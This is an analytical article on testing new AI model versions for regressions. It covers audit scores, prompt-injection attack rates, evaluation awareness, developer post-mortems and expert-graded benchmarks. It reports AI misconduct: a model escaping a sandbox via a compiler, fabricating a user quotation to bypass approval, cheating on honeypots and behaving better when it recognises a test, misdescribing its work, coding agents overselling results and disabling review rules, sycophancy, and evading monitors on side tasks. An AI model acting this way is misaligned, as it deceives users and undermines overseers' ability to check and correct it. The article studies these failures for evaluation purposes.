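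It's also unclear how large a rise in an audit score would change a decision. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) raises the same issue about the biological tests in the next system card, where the numbers rose but stayed below the threshold, and wants Anthropic to explain what higher number would have crossed it. If developers answered this question for audit scores before seeing the results, "slight regression" would be easier to interpret.

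### When the attacker changes the ranking

One set of results in the Fable 5.1 card shows how much a comparison of versions can depend on the model that generates the test. The security company Gray Swan supplies an automated attacker called Shade, which hides malicious instructions in material that a coding agent reads. Gray Swan trained one attacker on earlier Claude models and then built a stronger one with longer training and more varied attacks. Both made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. Anthropic reports these success rates for models with extended thinking and without an extra layer of protection:

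| Tested model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.7% | 86.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% |

Opus 5 did far better than Fable 5.1 against the earlier attacker, but worst of all the models against the stronger one. A developer with only the earlier attacker would have reported a regression from Opus 5 to Fable 5.1, and one with only the stronger attacker would have reported a large improvement.

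Both results, however, mostly reflect an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, because Anthropic's safeguards pass it any request to Fable 5.1 that appears to concern hacking. Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests in the first test and about 64% in the second, and all the successful attacks were against it. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 itself answered in the second test, but those requests may have been easier to withstand because they hadn't set off the safeguards.

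The combined figure is the right one for customers, who get the combined system, but it is nearly useless for deciding whether training made the model more robust. The behavioural audit had a milder version of this problem. Fable 5.1 with its safeguards scored slightly worse than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the older models answered some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused.

Gray Swan also found a mistake in its results for previous cards. A change in the default settings of Anthropic's interface had switched thinking on in runs that Gray Swan had labelled "without thinking". Comparisons using those labels would have been wrong, even though no judge had erred and no model had changed.

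### Claude's part in testing Claude

The Fable 5.1 card reports that other Claude models did several jobs in the assessment. Claude Opus 4.8 read transcripts from the model's training and flagged attempts to cheat, such as looking for hidden answers. On one large family of coding tasks, Mythos 5.1 cheated successfully in about 0.06% of episodes, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier models. Opus 4.8 also flagged episodes in which the model reasoned about a grader that its instructions hadn't mentioned.

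Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 a near-final draft of the alignment chapter and access to many internal discussions, and asked whether the draft misrepresented those discussions or left out important concerns. Mythos 5 judged the draft accurate and unusually candid, but pointed out some omissions, including gaps in the audit that staff had identified. Anthropic broadly agreed and printed the review with a reply, in which it said that the main gap concerned behaviour too rare to characterise with any feasible number of audit conversations.

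Anthropic had done much the same with its August 2026 risk report, which the outside evaluator METR has since reviewed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Mythos 5 took 24 minutes and that its output began with a disclosure of its conflict of interest.

A review like this checks the reporting and can catch a sentence that contradicts an internal document, but it adds little evidence about the model. If the audit never tested a situation, the internal discussions may not mention it either.

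Anthropic also checks whether its models grade other Claude models too leniently. For Mythos Preview, score trends were consistent whichever of two models was the auditor, and the summary of that card reports no evidence of self-favouring. This consistency rules out a bias that only one of the two auditors has, but not a weakness that both share. Mythos 5.1 was the first model since Opus 4.7 to grade transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them. Most of that leniency should cancel out in a comparison between two Claude versions, but not in a comparison with another developer's model.

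The clearest failure in the card came from using older models to check the training tasks of newer ones. Before adding a computer-use task to training, Anthropic had models try to exploit it, but those models were less capable than Mythos 5.1 and missed some of the exploits it later found. For instance, some tasks showed a login screen without supplying a password, and training rewarded the model for guessing one. People noticed this while reviewing transcripts. Anthropic then audited every computer-use task and flagged about half as rewarding or allowing this kind of exploit.

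These were training tasks, but regression tests that an older model has checked for loopholes could have the same weakness. The new version might find a way to pass without doing the work, which would raise its score. Anthropic has since found that weaker models detect more of these loopholes when they get much more computing time and better instructions, so an older model can still be useful.

### Incidents that the audits missed

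According to the card, outside evaluators rather than Anthropic's own tests caught several recent incidents. In one incident, a partner had confined Fable 5.1 to a sandbox, a closed environment, but let it send code to a compiler outside. In one of thousands of trials, the model wrote code that fetched files from outside the sandbox during compilation. Anthropic rated the severity low because the model didn't hide what it had done or alter anything outside the test.

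If a behavior occurs once in 3,000 trials of a situation, an audit that tests that exact situation 362 times has about an 11% chance of seeing it. Anthropic's audit also has limited coverage of very long tasks and of settings with several AI agents.

The partner searched its older records and found that Fable 5 had done the same thing, so the behaviour was not new in Fable 5.1. A developer who looked only at the latest version's transcripts could have mistaken an old fault for a regression. The partner had fixed the vulnerability before it tested Opus 5, so nobody knows what that model would have done. Repairing a flawed test is right, but versions that weren't tested before the repair can no longer be compared with those that were.

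Anthropic also monitors how its own staff use a new model, which can reveal situations that no auditor thought of. In one case, Fable 5.1 needed a user's approval to delete something and made up a quotation from the user. The monitoring found such circumvention in fewer than 0.01% of completions. Comparing versions is difficult here too, because other things can change along with the model. Anthropic thought Fable 5.1 might be slightly more prone to misstate users' wishes when instructing other agents, but changes in its safeguards and instructions could equally explain the increase.

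### When the model can tell it is being tested

An audit predicts a model's ordinary behaviour only if the model behaves the same way during the audit. A model with evaluation awareness can recognise a test and may then behave more carefully than usual. A better judge cannot fix the resulting error, because even a perfectly graded transcript would record the more careful behaviour.

The error also differs between versions. Suppose the old housing assistant gives away the key-safe code in 10% of the conversations it takes to be real, and the new one in 12%. Both give it away in only 2% of the conversations they recognise as tests, but the new version recognises more of the tests.

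| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Gives away the code when it takes the conversation to be real | 10% | 12% |
| Gives away the code when it recognises a test | 2% | 2% |
| Share of audit conversations it recognises | 20% | 50% |
| Rate in the audit | 8.4% | 7.0% |

The audit shows an improvement of 1.4 points, but real tenants face a loss of 2 points. A more capable model is often better at spotting a test, so the error tends to make the new version look better than it is.

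Petri 2.0 is designed to make tests harder to recognise. A classifier checks each message from the auditor before the tested model sees it, and sends implausible ones back for a rewrite. Anthropic's researchers also rewrote the seed instructions, adding ordinary detail and making temptations less obvious. Across the Claude models, the classifier alone lowered evaluation awareness by a median of 37%, the new instructions alone by 22%, and both together by 47%. These figures cover only cases where the model wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested. Anthropic expected unspoken awareness to fall as well but had no firm evidence that it did.

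Several models took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative in Petri 2, whose tests were more realistic than Petri 1's. Researchers who read the transcripts found that this was probably because the temptation now came later and among mundane material, so some models missed it. A developer who tested the old model with Petri 1 and the new one with Petri 2 could have mistaken the drop for an improvement in the model.

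Some clues that a scenario is a test cannot be removed because the test depends on them. To find out whether a model will abuse unusual authority, the auditor must give it that authority, which is itself a clue.

The newest Claude models seem more aware of tests than earlier ones. For Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal activity to look for signs that it was treating the situation as a test. A judge then decided whether this had affected a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the results from the system card: 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, against 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

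cheema's complaint is that the card offers little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, either in direction or in size. That is the number a regression test needs. Leaving out the 43% and comparing versions on the rest wouldn't supply it, because the scenarios that a model recognises are probably the most tempting ones. The measurement also relies on a judge. In the earlier case of Mythos Preview, evaluation awareness rose by about 30% compared with Opus 4.6, but the summary of that card attributes the rise more to how the model phrased its refusals than to a change in its reasoning.

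### One added line

In a small experiment from the same week, peralice (2026) measured the effect directly by putting models into a honeypot, a programming task with a tempting way to cheat. Some prompts began with the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* reports how often each version cheated.

| | Without the line | With the line |
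|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Fable 5.2 cheated less than Fable 5.1 both with and without the line, but the gap was 46 points with it and 23 points without it. An audit could similarly exaggerate progress if its scenarios are recognizable as tests.

The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. It used a single environment, and the added line had seemed the most revealing in earlier work. Telling a model it is being tested also differs from leaving it to guess. The result shows that Fable 5.2's behaviour can depend heavily on whether it expects a test, but the experiment did not measure how often it expects one.

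On a wider set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on average, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next best model. Fable 5.2's rate was close to zero in most environments. When peralice skimmed the runs that the grader had flagged, Fable 5.2's explanations were so plausible that the grader seemed wrong. A closer look showed that the grader was right. The explanations gave slightly different numbers from the ones in the code, and the differences changed what the solutions did.

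In this case, a person almost overruled a correct grader. If peralice had been producing reference labels and had stopped after skimming, those labels would have made the grader look too strict and the model look honest. Anyone who labels agents' work has to compare the agent's account with what the agent did, and that step is easier to skip when the account is better written.

peralice also tried an ordinary public coding task that happened to have a loophole, and Fable 5.2 exploited it. The tentative conclusion was that Fable 5.2 misdescribes its work and takes advantage of weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does, and that the big change is confined to situations it can tell apart from normal work. If so, the drop from 30% to 10% says little about what a customer would experience.

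### A conversation judged by the model that held it

Developers can judge real conversations instead of invented scenarios, which the model might recognise as staged. In the self-assessment study by Zhang and colleagues, Claude assessed each conversation straight after responding. On Fable 5, it flagged 78% of what a stronger classifier flagged, with a false alarm rate of 1%.

On Fable 5, the self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that another classifier flagged, but the share of all harmful conversations that it catches could be lower or higher. Suppose the classifier detects 80% of harmful conversations and never flags a harmless one. If the self-assessment misses every harmful conversation that the classifier misses, it catches 0.78 × 0.80, or 62%, of them all. If it instead catches every one that the classifier misses, it catches 82%, and some of its apparent false alarms would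 be correct.

The lower figure seems more likely, since a model that misunderstood a coded request when it answered may well misunderstand it again when assessing itself. But self-assessment could work well in cases where a model recognises a harmful request, complies anyway and then reports it.

For comparing releases, a developer could give up some of that convenience and have one fixed version assess a sample of both versions' conversations.

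### Why developers use a relative

Developers automate these audits mainly because of the volume of testing needed. Anthropic argues that the number and complexity of behaviours worth testing far exceed what researchers can check by hand. For the Fable 5.1 card, experts read hundreds of transcripts, while the automated tests generated tens of thousands. A rare fault is more likely to turn up in the larger set, even if the AI judge reading it is worse than an expert.

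Speed also matters when releases are a few months apart. Anthropic points out that tests can become obsolete because they leak into training data or because new models become too capable for them. Gupta and colleagues needed only a few days to design and produce Bloom's four benchmarks, on subjects such as sabotage and self-preservation, and to run them on 16 models.

An auditor model from the same family as the model it tests may also be better at choosing where to look for problems. Opus 4.1 was best at drawing out the habits planted in other Claude models, and a developer can give its own model access to internal discussions that it would never send to a competitor's. But the evidence that Opus 4.1 has special knowledge of Claude models is thin. It may just be good at conversation, and nobody tried the same experiment on GPT models to see whether GPT-5 would then do best.

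None of these advantages requires every role to go to the same family. An auditor only has to find bad behaviour, so a biased one does limited harm if other auditors work alongside it, whereas a biased judge affects every score. This makes Petri 2.0's mix of auditors and judges from different developers sensible, even though unrelated judges share many mistakes. But the newest model is often more capable than any model available to audit it, and mixing developers doesn't solve that problem. In some of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 was better than every other model at completing a hidden side task without detection, which Anthropic takes as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor.

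## Regressions that reached users before tests caught them

OpenAI and Anthropic have published post-mortems that describe in some detail how regressions got past their own tests. Three of these cover the year from April 2025 to April 2026, and in each case users complained before the developer found the cause. Only the first case involves a newly trained model. In the other two, Anthropic made the product worse by changing the software or servers around its models.

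### A flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Complaints began at once. That Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

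The update combined several changes, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

The combined model also did well on the offline tests, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour discouraged it, and some of its researchers were studying related problems, but that work wasn't yet part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users. The model-written questions that Perez and colleagues published in 2022 include some on sycophancy, so an AI-written test might have helped.

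The trial with real users gave a misleading result. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that users preferred the candidate, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI's trials count thumbs-up clicks, among other things, and the company had just trained the model on the same kind of clicks. A model that has learned to win approval tends to score well on measures of approval, so the trial was a poor check on that part of the training. *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) quotes a related suggestion by the researcher John Schulman that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer.

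The staff who tried the model by hand came closest to catching the fault. OpenAI says some of them felt the behaviour was slightly off, but that sycophancy did not come up explicitly in this testing. But employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries say the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. If they are right, staff had identified the problem before the release, and the failure lay in how OpenAI weighed the evidence. Either way, OpenAI gave the good scores and the trial more weight than the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

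Lambert is more sympathetic, because researchers are used to trusting what they can measure. He also asks whether the new version might have been a better assistant for most purposes and bad only for personal reflection and debate. If so, the average preference would have been accurate but would still have hidden the harm.

Restoring the old version didn't fully solve the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the March version, GG, was itself too flattering, but OpenAI didn't want to lose its gains in mathematics, science and coding by going back further. A test that compares each version only with the one before can miss this kind of slow decline. If each of five releases makes a model 2 points more sycophantic and the test can't detect a 2-point change, the model gets 10 points worse without failing a test. Also comparing each release with a fixed older version would show the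 total decline.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the evidence is only qualitative. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

### Three faults in the servers behind Claude

In August 2025, users began to report that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes this to three bugs in the infrastructure that runs the models.

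The first bug appeared on 5 August and sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

The other two bugs began on 25 and 26 August. One was a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English reply might contain a Thai word, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. The other was in the fast, approximate method Claude uses to find the most probable next tokens. Under some conditions, the method returned completely wrong ones. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden this fault until Anthropic removed the workaround, believing that new code had fixed the underlying problem.

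Anthropic reversed the wrong setting on 2 September. On 4 September it began to correct the routing and removed the faulty token-picking code from one model. It removed that code from another model on 12 September. By 16 September the routing fix had reached Anthropic's own platforms and Google's cloud, but not yet all of Amazon's.

An error that affects 0.8% of requests is very hard to detect with a test suite. In a suite of 500 items with one request each, about four would go to the wrong servers. Even if all four failed when they would otherwise have passed, the score would fall by only 0.8 points, which is less than the 1.8-point standard error of one run at an 80% pass rate. In the worst hour, about 80 items would have gone to the wrong servers. If a quarter of those failed as a result, the score would have dropped by 4 points, about 1.5 times the standard error of the difference between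 two separate samples. To show even that drop, the suite would have had to run through the affected servers during that hour.

Regular users were much more likely to encounter the bug. At a rate of 0.8%, someone who sends 50 independent requests has a 33% chance of having at least one sent to the wrong type of server. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted this way. The errors weren't really independent, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server. Some people therefore got a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing, and their reports seemed to contradict each other.

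Anthropic also says its evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. For example, a corrupted token might put a syntax error into a program. The agent runs the program, reads the error message, corrects the line and passes the final test. The suite counts this as a success, although the user saw the mistake and had to wait for the fix. If such errors occur in 10% of tasks and the agent repairs nine out of ten, the pass rate falls by only 1 percentage point. The number of failed commands per task would probably have revealed more. Similarly, if the housing association's assistant put a Thai word in its reply but still recorded the plumber's visit, a check of the database would pass.

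The bugs were also hard to investigate. Anthropic's privacy controls limit engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users haven't submitted as feedback. The token-picking bug appeared and disappeared depending on unrelated conditions, such as whether debugging tools were on, and the same prompt could work once and then fail.

Anthropic concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. It has since developed tests that better distinguish working implementations from broken ones, and it said it would run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers.

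### Two months of complaints about Claude Code

In March and April 2026, Anthropic made three changes to Claude Code that users experienced as a loss of quality. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains how each one reached users without being caught.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort, the setting that controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. At high effort, Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Internal tests had shown slightly lower intelligence at medium effort but much shorter waits on most tasks, and Anthropic accepted the trade-off. Users complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

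The tests had worked in this case, but they couldn't measure how much intelligence users would give up for speed. Most people stayed on medium effort even after Anthropic made the setting more prominent, and if nobody had complained, that usage data might have suggested they were satisfied.

The second change, introduced on 26 March, was meant to make it cheaper to resume a session that had been idle for over an hour. Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, when the user came back, but a bug made it do so again at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude gradually lost the record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users found it forgetful and repetitive.

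This bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff. A test that starts a new session and finishes within an hour could not have triggered it. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and released a fix on 10 April.

The third change was an instruction for Claude to write no more than 25 words between uses of its tools, and no more than 100 in a final answer unless the task required more. Anthropic found no regressions in several weeks of internal testing and added the instruction on 16 April, the day it released Claude Opus 4.7. While investigating the complaints, it ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the system prompt to measure each line's effect. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed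 the instruction on 20 April.

The original suite evidently didn't cover whatever the instruction had damaged. Even with the right tasks, a drop this small is hard to detect. By the earlier formula, detecting a fall from 80% to 77% takes about 2,900 separate items per version. When a developer runs many evaluations, one of them may also show a 3% drop by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation here because two models showed the same drop, and removing one line was an easy precaution. The timing could also have caused confusion, since anyone who noticed a decline on 16 April had good reason to blame the new model instead of the prompt.

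Anthropic now plans to run a broad suite of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. Changes that might reduce the model's intelligence will also get a longer trial period and a gradual release.

### Causes that the developers name

| | GPT-4o | Claude | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 24–29 April 2025 | 5 August–16 September 2025 | 4 March–20 April 2026 |
| What changed | The model | Routing, server settings and token-picking code | Default effort, stored reasoning and system prompt |
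| What the tests showed | Good scores, and a successful user trial | No clear decline | A small, known loss from lower effort; nothing wrong with the other changes |
| Who noticed | Some expert testers, then users | Users | Users |
| Main weakness | No release test for sycophancy; approval mistaken for quality | Noisy tests, and few of them on live systems | Narrow tests; users' priorities misjudged |
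| Main remedy | Sycophancy tests; behaviour can block a launch | More sensitive tests, run continuously on live systems | Broader tests for each prompt change; gradual releases |

In these reports, the developers describe gaps in coverage, noisy measurements and signals from users that they misread. None of them blames tests or judges from the model's own family. Same-family testing may still have contributed, because the reports don't identify which models, if any, wrote or graded the evaluations that looked good.

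The closest these accounts come to discussing AI-written or AI-graded tests is a remark about code review. Anthropic later ran its AI review tool on the change that had deleted Claude's reasoning. Given all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 didn't. Both are Claude models, so the comparison gives some evidence about capability but none about whether another developer's model would have done better.

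The three post-mortems also can't show how often testing fails, because developers write them only after somebody notices a failure. They leave out the regressions that nobody noticed and the ones that tests stopped. Suppose a company's changes cause 100 regressions, its tests stop 95, and users notice two of the remaining five. The public record would contain two failures, the same as if the changes had caused only five regressions, the tests had stopped none, and users had noticed two.

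Post-mortems probably also overrepresent conspicuous faults. Users notice flattery, stray Thai characters and an assistant that loses track of its task. A tenant whose assistant leaves out a warning about electricity is unlikely to complain, because the tenant doesn't know it is missing. If a judge model from the same family as the assistant also misses the omission, the failure may never lead to a post-mortem.

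### Complaints as evidence

Users exposed most of these faults, but the number of complaints is an unreliable measure of quality. Willison, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, considered the August 2025 problems notable because such complaints often turn out to be unfounded. In both 2025 and 2026, Anthropic found the early reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback.

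Complaints about Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, increased around the launch of a new model in September 2025, although neither staff use nor the main product metrics showed an obvious decline. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that engineers who investigated full-time for a week found some small faults but no single large one. Some older hardware gave slightly worse results, and a bug that made Codex switch languages mid-sentence affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

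Some of the decline probably came from changes in how people used Codex. When a conversation gets too long, Codex replaces it with a summary, and Codex becomes less accurate with each summary. A growing share of sessions were long enough for this to happen. People were also connecting more external tools, while Codex did better with simpler setups in OpenAI's evaluations. Users could therefore get worse results even if the model stayed the same, and a fixed test suite wouldn't show it.

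Complaints are more useful when engineers can trace them. OpenAI added a feedback command that linked each report to a conversation and the hardware that handled it, and the team was soon sorting through more than 100 issues a day. Users without that information can correctly notice a decline but misidentify its cause. When one user posted a detailed analysis of Claude Code's decline, bcherny, from the Claude Code team, replied that one of the suspected changes hid the model's reasoning from the screen without affecting the reasoning itself.

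Developers can also miss a fault because their staff use a different version of the product. During the Codex investigation, OpenAI moved all internal use to the setup customers used. After the Claude Code problems, Anthropic decided that more of its staff should use the exact public version.

### Reading real coding sessions

Monitoring real use can reveal failures that nobody complained about, and it gives the model fewer signs that it is being tested. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined about 8,600 real coding sessions for the research organisation Transluce. Roughly 5,000 came from the public dataset SWE-chat, and the rest came from Transluce's own use of coding agents.

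The study measured two behaviours. Overselling means giving the user a better impression of the work than the evidence supports. In one session, an agent said it had converted a set of tests, although it had deleted one it couldn't get to work. Monitor evasion means weakening a check on the agent's work without permission. One agent removed the rule requiring review, merged its own code and then put the rule back. A case counted as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as putting unreviewed code into production.

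| | Public sessions | Transluce's sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Overselling, all cases | 34.7% | 5.7% |
| Overselling, severe | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| Monitor evasion, all cases | 14.7% | 0.7% |
| Monitor evasion, severe | 1.9% | 0.0% |

The study's headline figure of around 2% for each behaviour applies only to the public sessions. Across both sets, the rates of severe cases are about 1%.

Claude Opus 5 labelled the sessions using a detailed rubric for each behaviour. Another Claude model had drafted the rubrics from the researchers' descriptions and examples, and the researchers reviewed them and rewrote parts by hand. They then tried the rubrics on 100 random sessions, read cases the judge had labelled severe, and compared its labels with a small set of their own. After several rounds of revision, they had GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from another developer, make the best case against each severe label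 and decide whether to overturn it. The researchers reviewed the disagreements and revised the rubrics again.

These checks were designed mainly to prevent false alarms among the severe cases, and they provide much less evidence about missed cases. At a rate of 2%, a random sample of 100 sessions contains only about two severe cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed only sessions that the judge had flagged. The study reports no error rates for the judge. At least 95% of the public sessions used Claude models, so a Claude judge was mostly grading Claude models, and any leniency or shared blind spot would make the reported rates too low. Transluce also found omissions harder to detect than actions, because the judge has to search a whole session to confirm that something never happened.

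A few users can strongly affect such figures. One user's sessions contained 41 severe cases of monitor evasion, almost half the total. Transluce thinks this may be because that user had written explicit review rules, which gave the agent something to evade. If this user had stopped contributing sessions when a new model came out, the measured rate would have fallen sharply even if the new model was no better.

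Comparisons between versions are unreliable for a similar reason. The judge found overselling in 34.5% of 3,741 sessions with Opus 4.6 and in 17.4% of 46 sessions with Opus 4.7. Chance alone probably doesn't explain a gap that large, but people may have given the two models different work. Transluce warns against drawing conclusions from the gap and says a fair comparison would require replaying the same tasks with each model.

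### Replaying conversations before a release

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a similar method that OpenAI has tried with ordinary chats. OpenAI takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last answer and has the candidate model write a new one. Graders estimate how often the candidate misbehaves, and after the release OpenAI compares the estimate with the rate in real use. The replayed conversations are also hard to recognise as tests. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of them as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and nearly all the items in some traditional test sets.

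*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports that across several releases, replays correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where the rate of a behaviour later rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts did so in 7 of the 13. But for GPT-5.4, where many of the rates had hardly changed, the replays were no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same.

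The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browsing tool as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the measured rate after release was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. GPT-5 Thinking graded both the replays and the real conversations, so if it misses some kinds of misbehaviour, both rates could be too low even when they agree.

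The method might have caught the GPT-4o update's sycophancy, which appeared in everyday conversations, if someone had told the grader to look for it or an open-ended audit had picked it up. It is less suited to rare faults, and OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. The chat replays also regenerate only one answer per conversation, so they could easily miss a problem that builds up over many turns, as the loss of reasoning did in Claude Code.

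## How people assess qualities that automatic scoring misses

Replaying real conversations shows what a new version would write, but someone still has to decide whether the new replies are worse. Suppose a tenant tells the housing association that her mother has died and asks how to end the tenancy. The old assistant offers condolences, explains the notice period and suggests a call. The new one gives the same facts in a list that begins with the date for returning the keys. A program that checks the facts would pass both replies, but most housing officers would consider the new one worse.

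Several qualities are hard to score automatically, including tone, judgement in complicated decisions, research taste (a sense of which ideas are worth pursuing), the usefulness of finished work, and the overall risk that a model is misaligned, meaning that it acts on aims its developer didn't intend. These qualities are hard to score for different reasons and need different remedies.

Some tasks, such as writing a letter for a bereaved tenant, have no answer key because many different replies would be good. People who know the work can usually still recognise a good reply, so a developer can ask them to write criteria or compare two replies.

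Experts sometimes disagree. One housing officer may think it kind to offer the tenant an extra week without rent, while another may think the assistant has no right to offer it. Asking more officers shows how large the split is but doesn't resolve it, so the association has to choose whose standard to apply.

Some effects appear only over time. For example, nobody can tell on release day whether tenants will come to trust the assistant enough to report leaks early. Even a unanimous panel can only predict this, and the association can check the prediction only by following up months later.

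### Research proposals that experts could agree on

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models' research taste by asking whether they can tell which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5 and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. Four researchers scored the proposals for each question, first alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

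Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing each researcher's preferences with those of the other pair, who had not been in the same discussion. Before discussion, the preferences matched 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence after discussion matched 68% of the time.

The paper attributes higher agreement to the combination of discussion and confidence filtering, but its figures provide little evidence that discussion helps on its own. Across all confidence levels, agreement fell from 53% before discussion to 49% after. Among strong-confidence preferences, it rose from 59% to 68%, but each group had only 65 to 76 comparisons, so chance could easily produce a 9-point difference.

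The recorded discussions show why talking might help. In 17% of disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one didn't know of relevant earlier work, both of which a conversation can fix. In another 23%, the researchers made different predictions, for instance about how widely a technique would work, which only an experiment could settle. In 21%, they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently, which even an experiment might not settle.

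For the final test, the team kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores after discussion. They limited each proposal to ten pairs, because one proposal would otherwise have appeared in 40 of the 166, and this left 92 pairs.

Other researchers agreed with these labels an estimated 77% of the time. Many pairs combine proposals written for different questions, so often no other researcher had scored both. To estimate agreement, the team drew a score for each proposal from researchers who had not discussed it with the labeller, then checked whether the higher score matched the label. For the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

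Claude Fable 5, the best of the models, chose the labelled proposal 60% of the time, give or take about 10 percentage points. The other models' results were not clearly better than chance. Fable 5 may have fallen short partly because it misunderstood the task. It was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. The researchers and the models were both instructed not to dwell on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models often did. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points.

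Filtering for agreement makes the labels more trustworthy, but it also removes the close calls, where a slight loss of judgement would probably show first, and the cases where good researchers reasonably disagree. If half the field likes risky ideas and a new version starts rating them all poorly, a test made of uncontroversial pairs may not detect the change.

Agreement among the researchers also doesn't show that they were right. Researchers who share a mistaken expectation will agree with one another, and a model that chose correctly would lose marks. Finding out which proposal was better would require carrying out both. One partial remedy is to keep the disputed pairs as a separate set with no right answer and record which experts each model version agrees with. This would reveal a large shift between versions, even if nobody could call it an error.

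### Business decisions graded by two experts

In *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), 47 professionals in finance, marketing, business and product management wrote 413 questions based on cases from their own work in Europe. With each question, the writer included a checklist of five to ten things that a good answer should do. Six models answered every question, and two experts graded each answer without knowing which model had written it. The experts scored each answer on five qualities, including reasoning and practicality, marked the checklist, and ranked the six answers. *EuroExec* kept their disagreements in the results. The work took each expert about five hours per question, and more than 4,000 hours in total.

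An answer counted as solving the question if it averaged at least 3 out of 5 and met at least 60% of the checklist. Fable 5 solved 56.9% of the questions and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 34.1%. Human experts, tested on a subset of 33 questions, solved 92.4%.

The gap between people and models is probably smaller than these figures suggest. The people who wrote the 33 human answers had also written the questions and checklists, so they knew what the graders would look for. Before adding a question to the test, they had to rewrite it or its checklist until Claude Haiku 4.5 met no more than 60% of the checklist items, which took about 30 attempts on average. This lowers the scores of models that share Claude Haiku 4.5's weaknesses.

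The two experts often disagreed. The paper compares their rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. If there are no ties, (1 + τ)/2 is the share of answer pairs that two rankings put in the same order. The experts' τ was 0.34, so they agreed on about 67% of pairs. They agreed more about the checklist (τ = 0.43), presumably because it depended less on personal taste.

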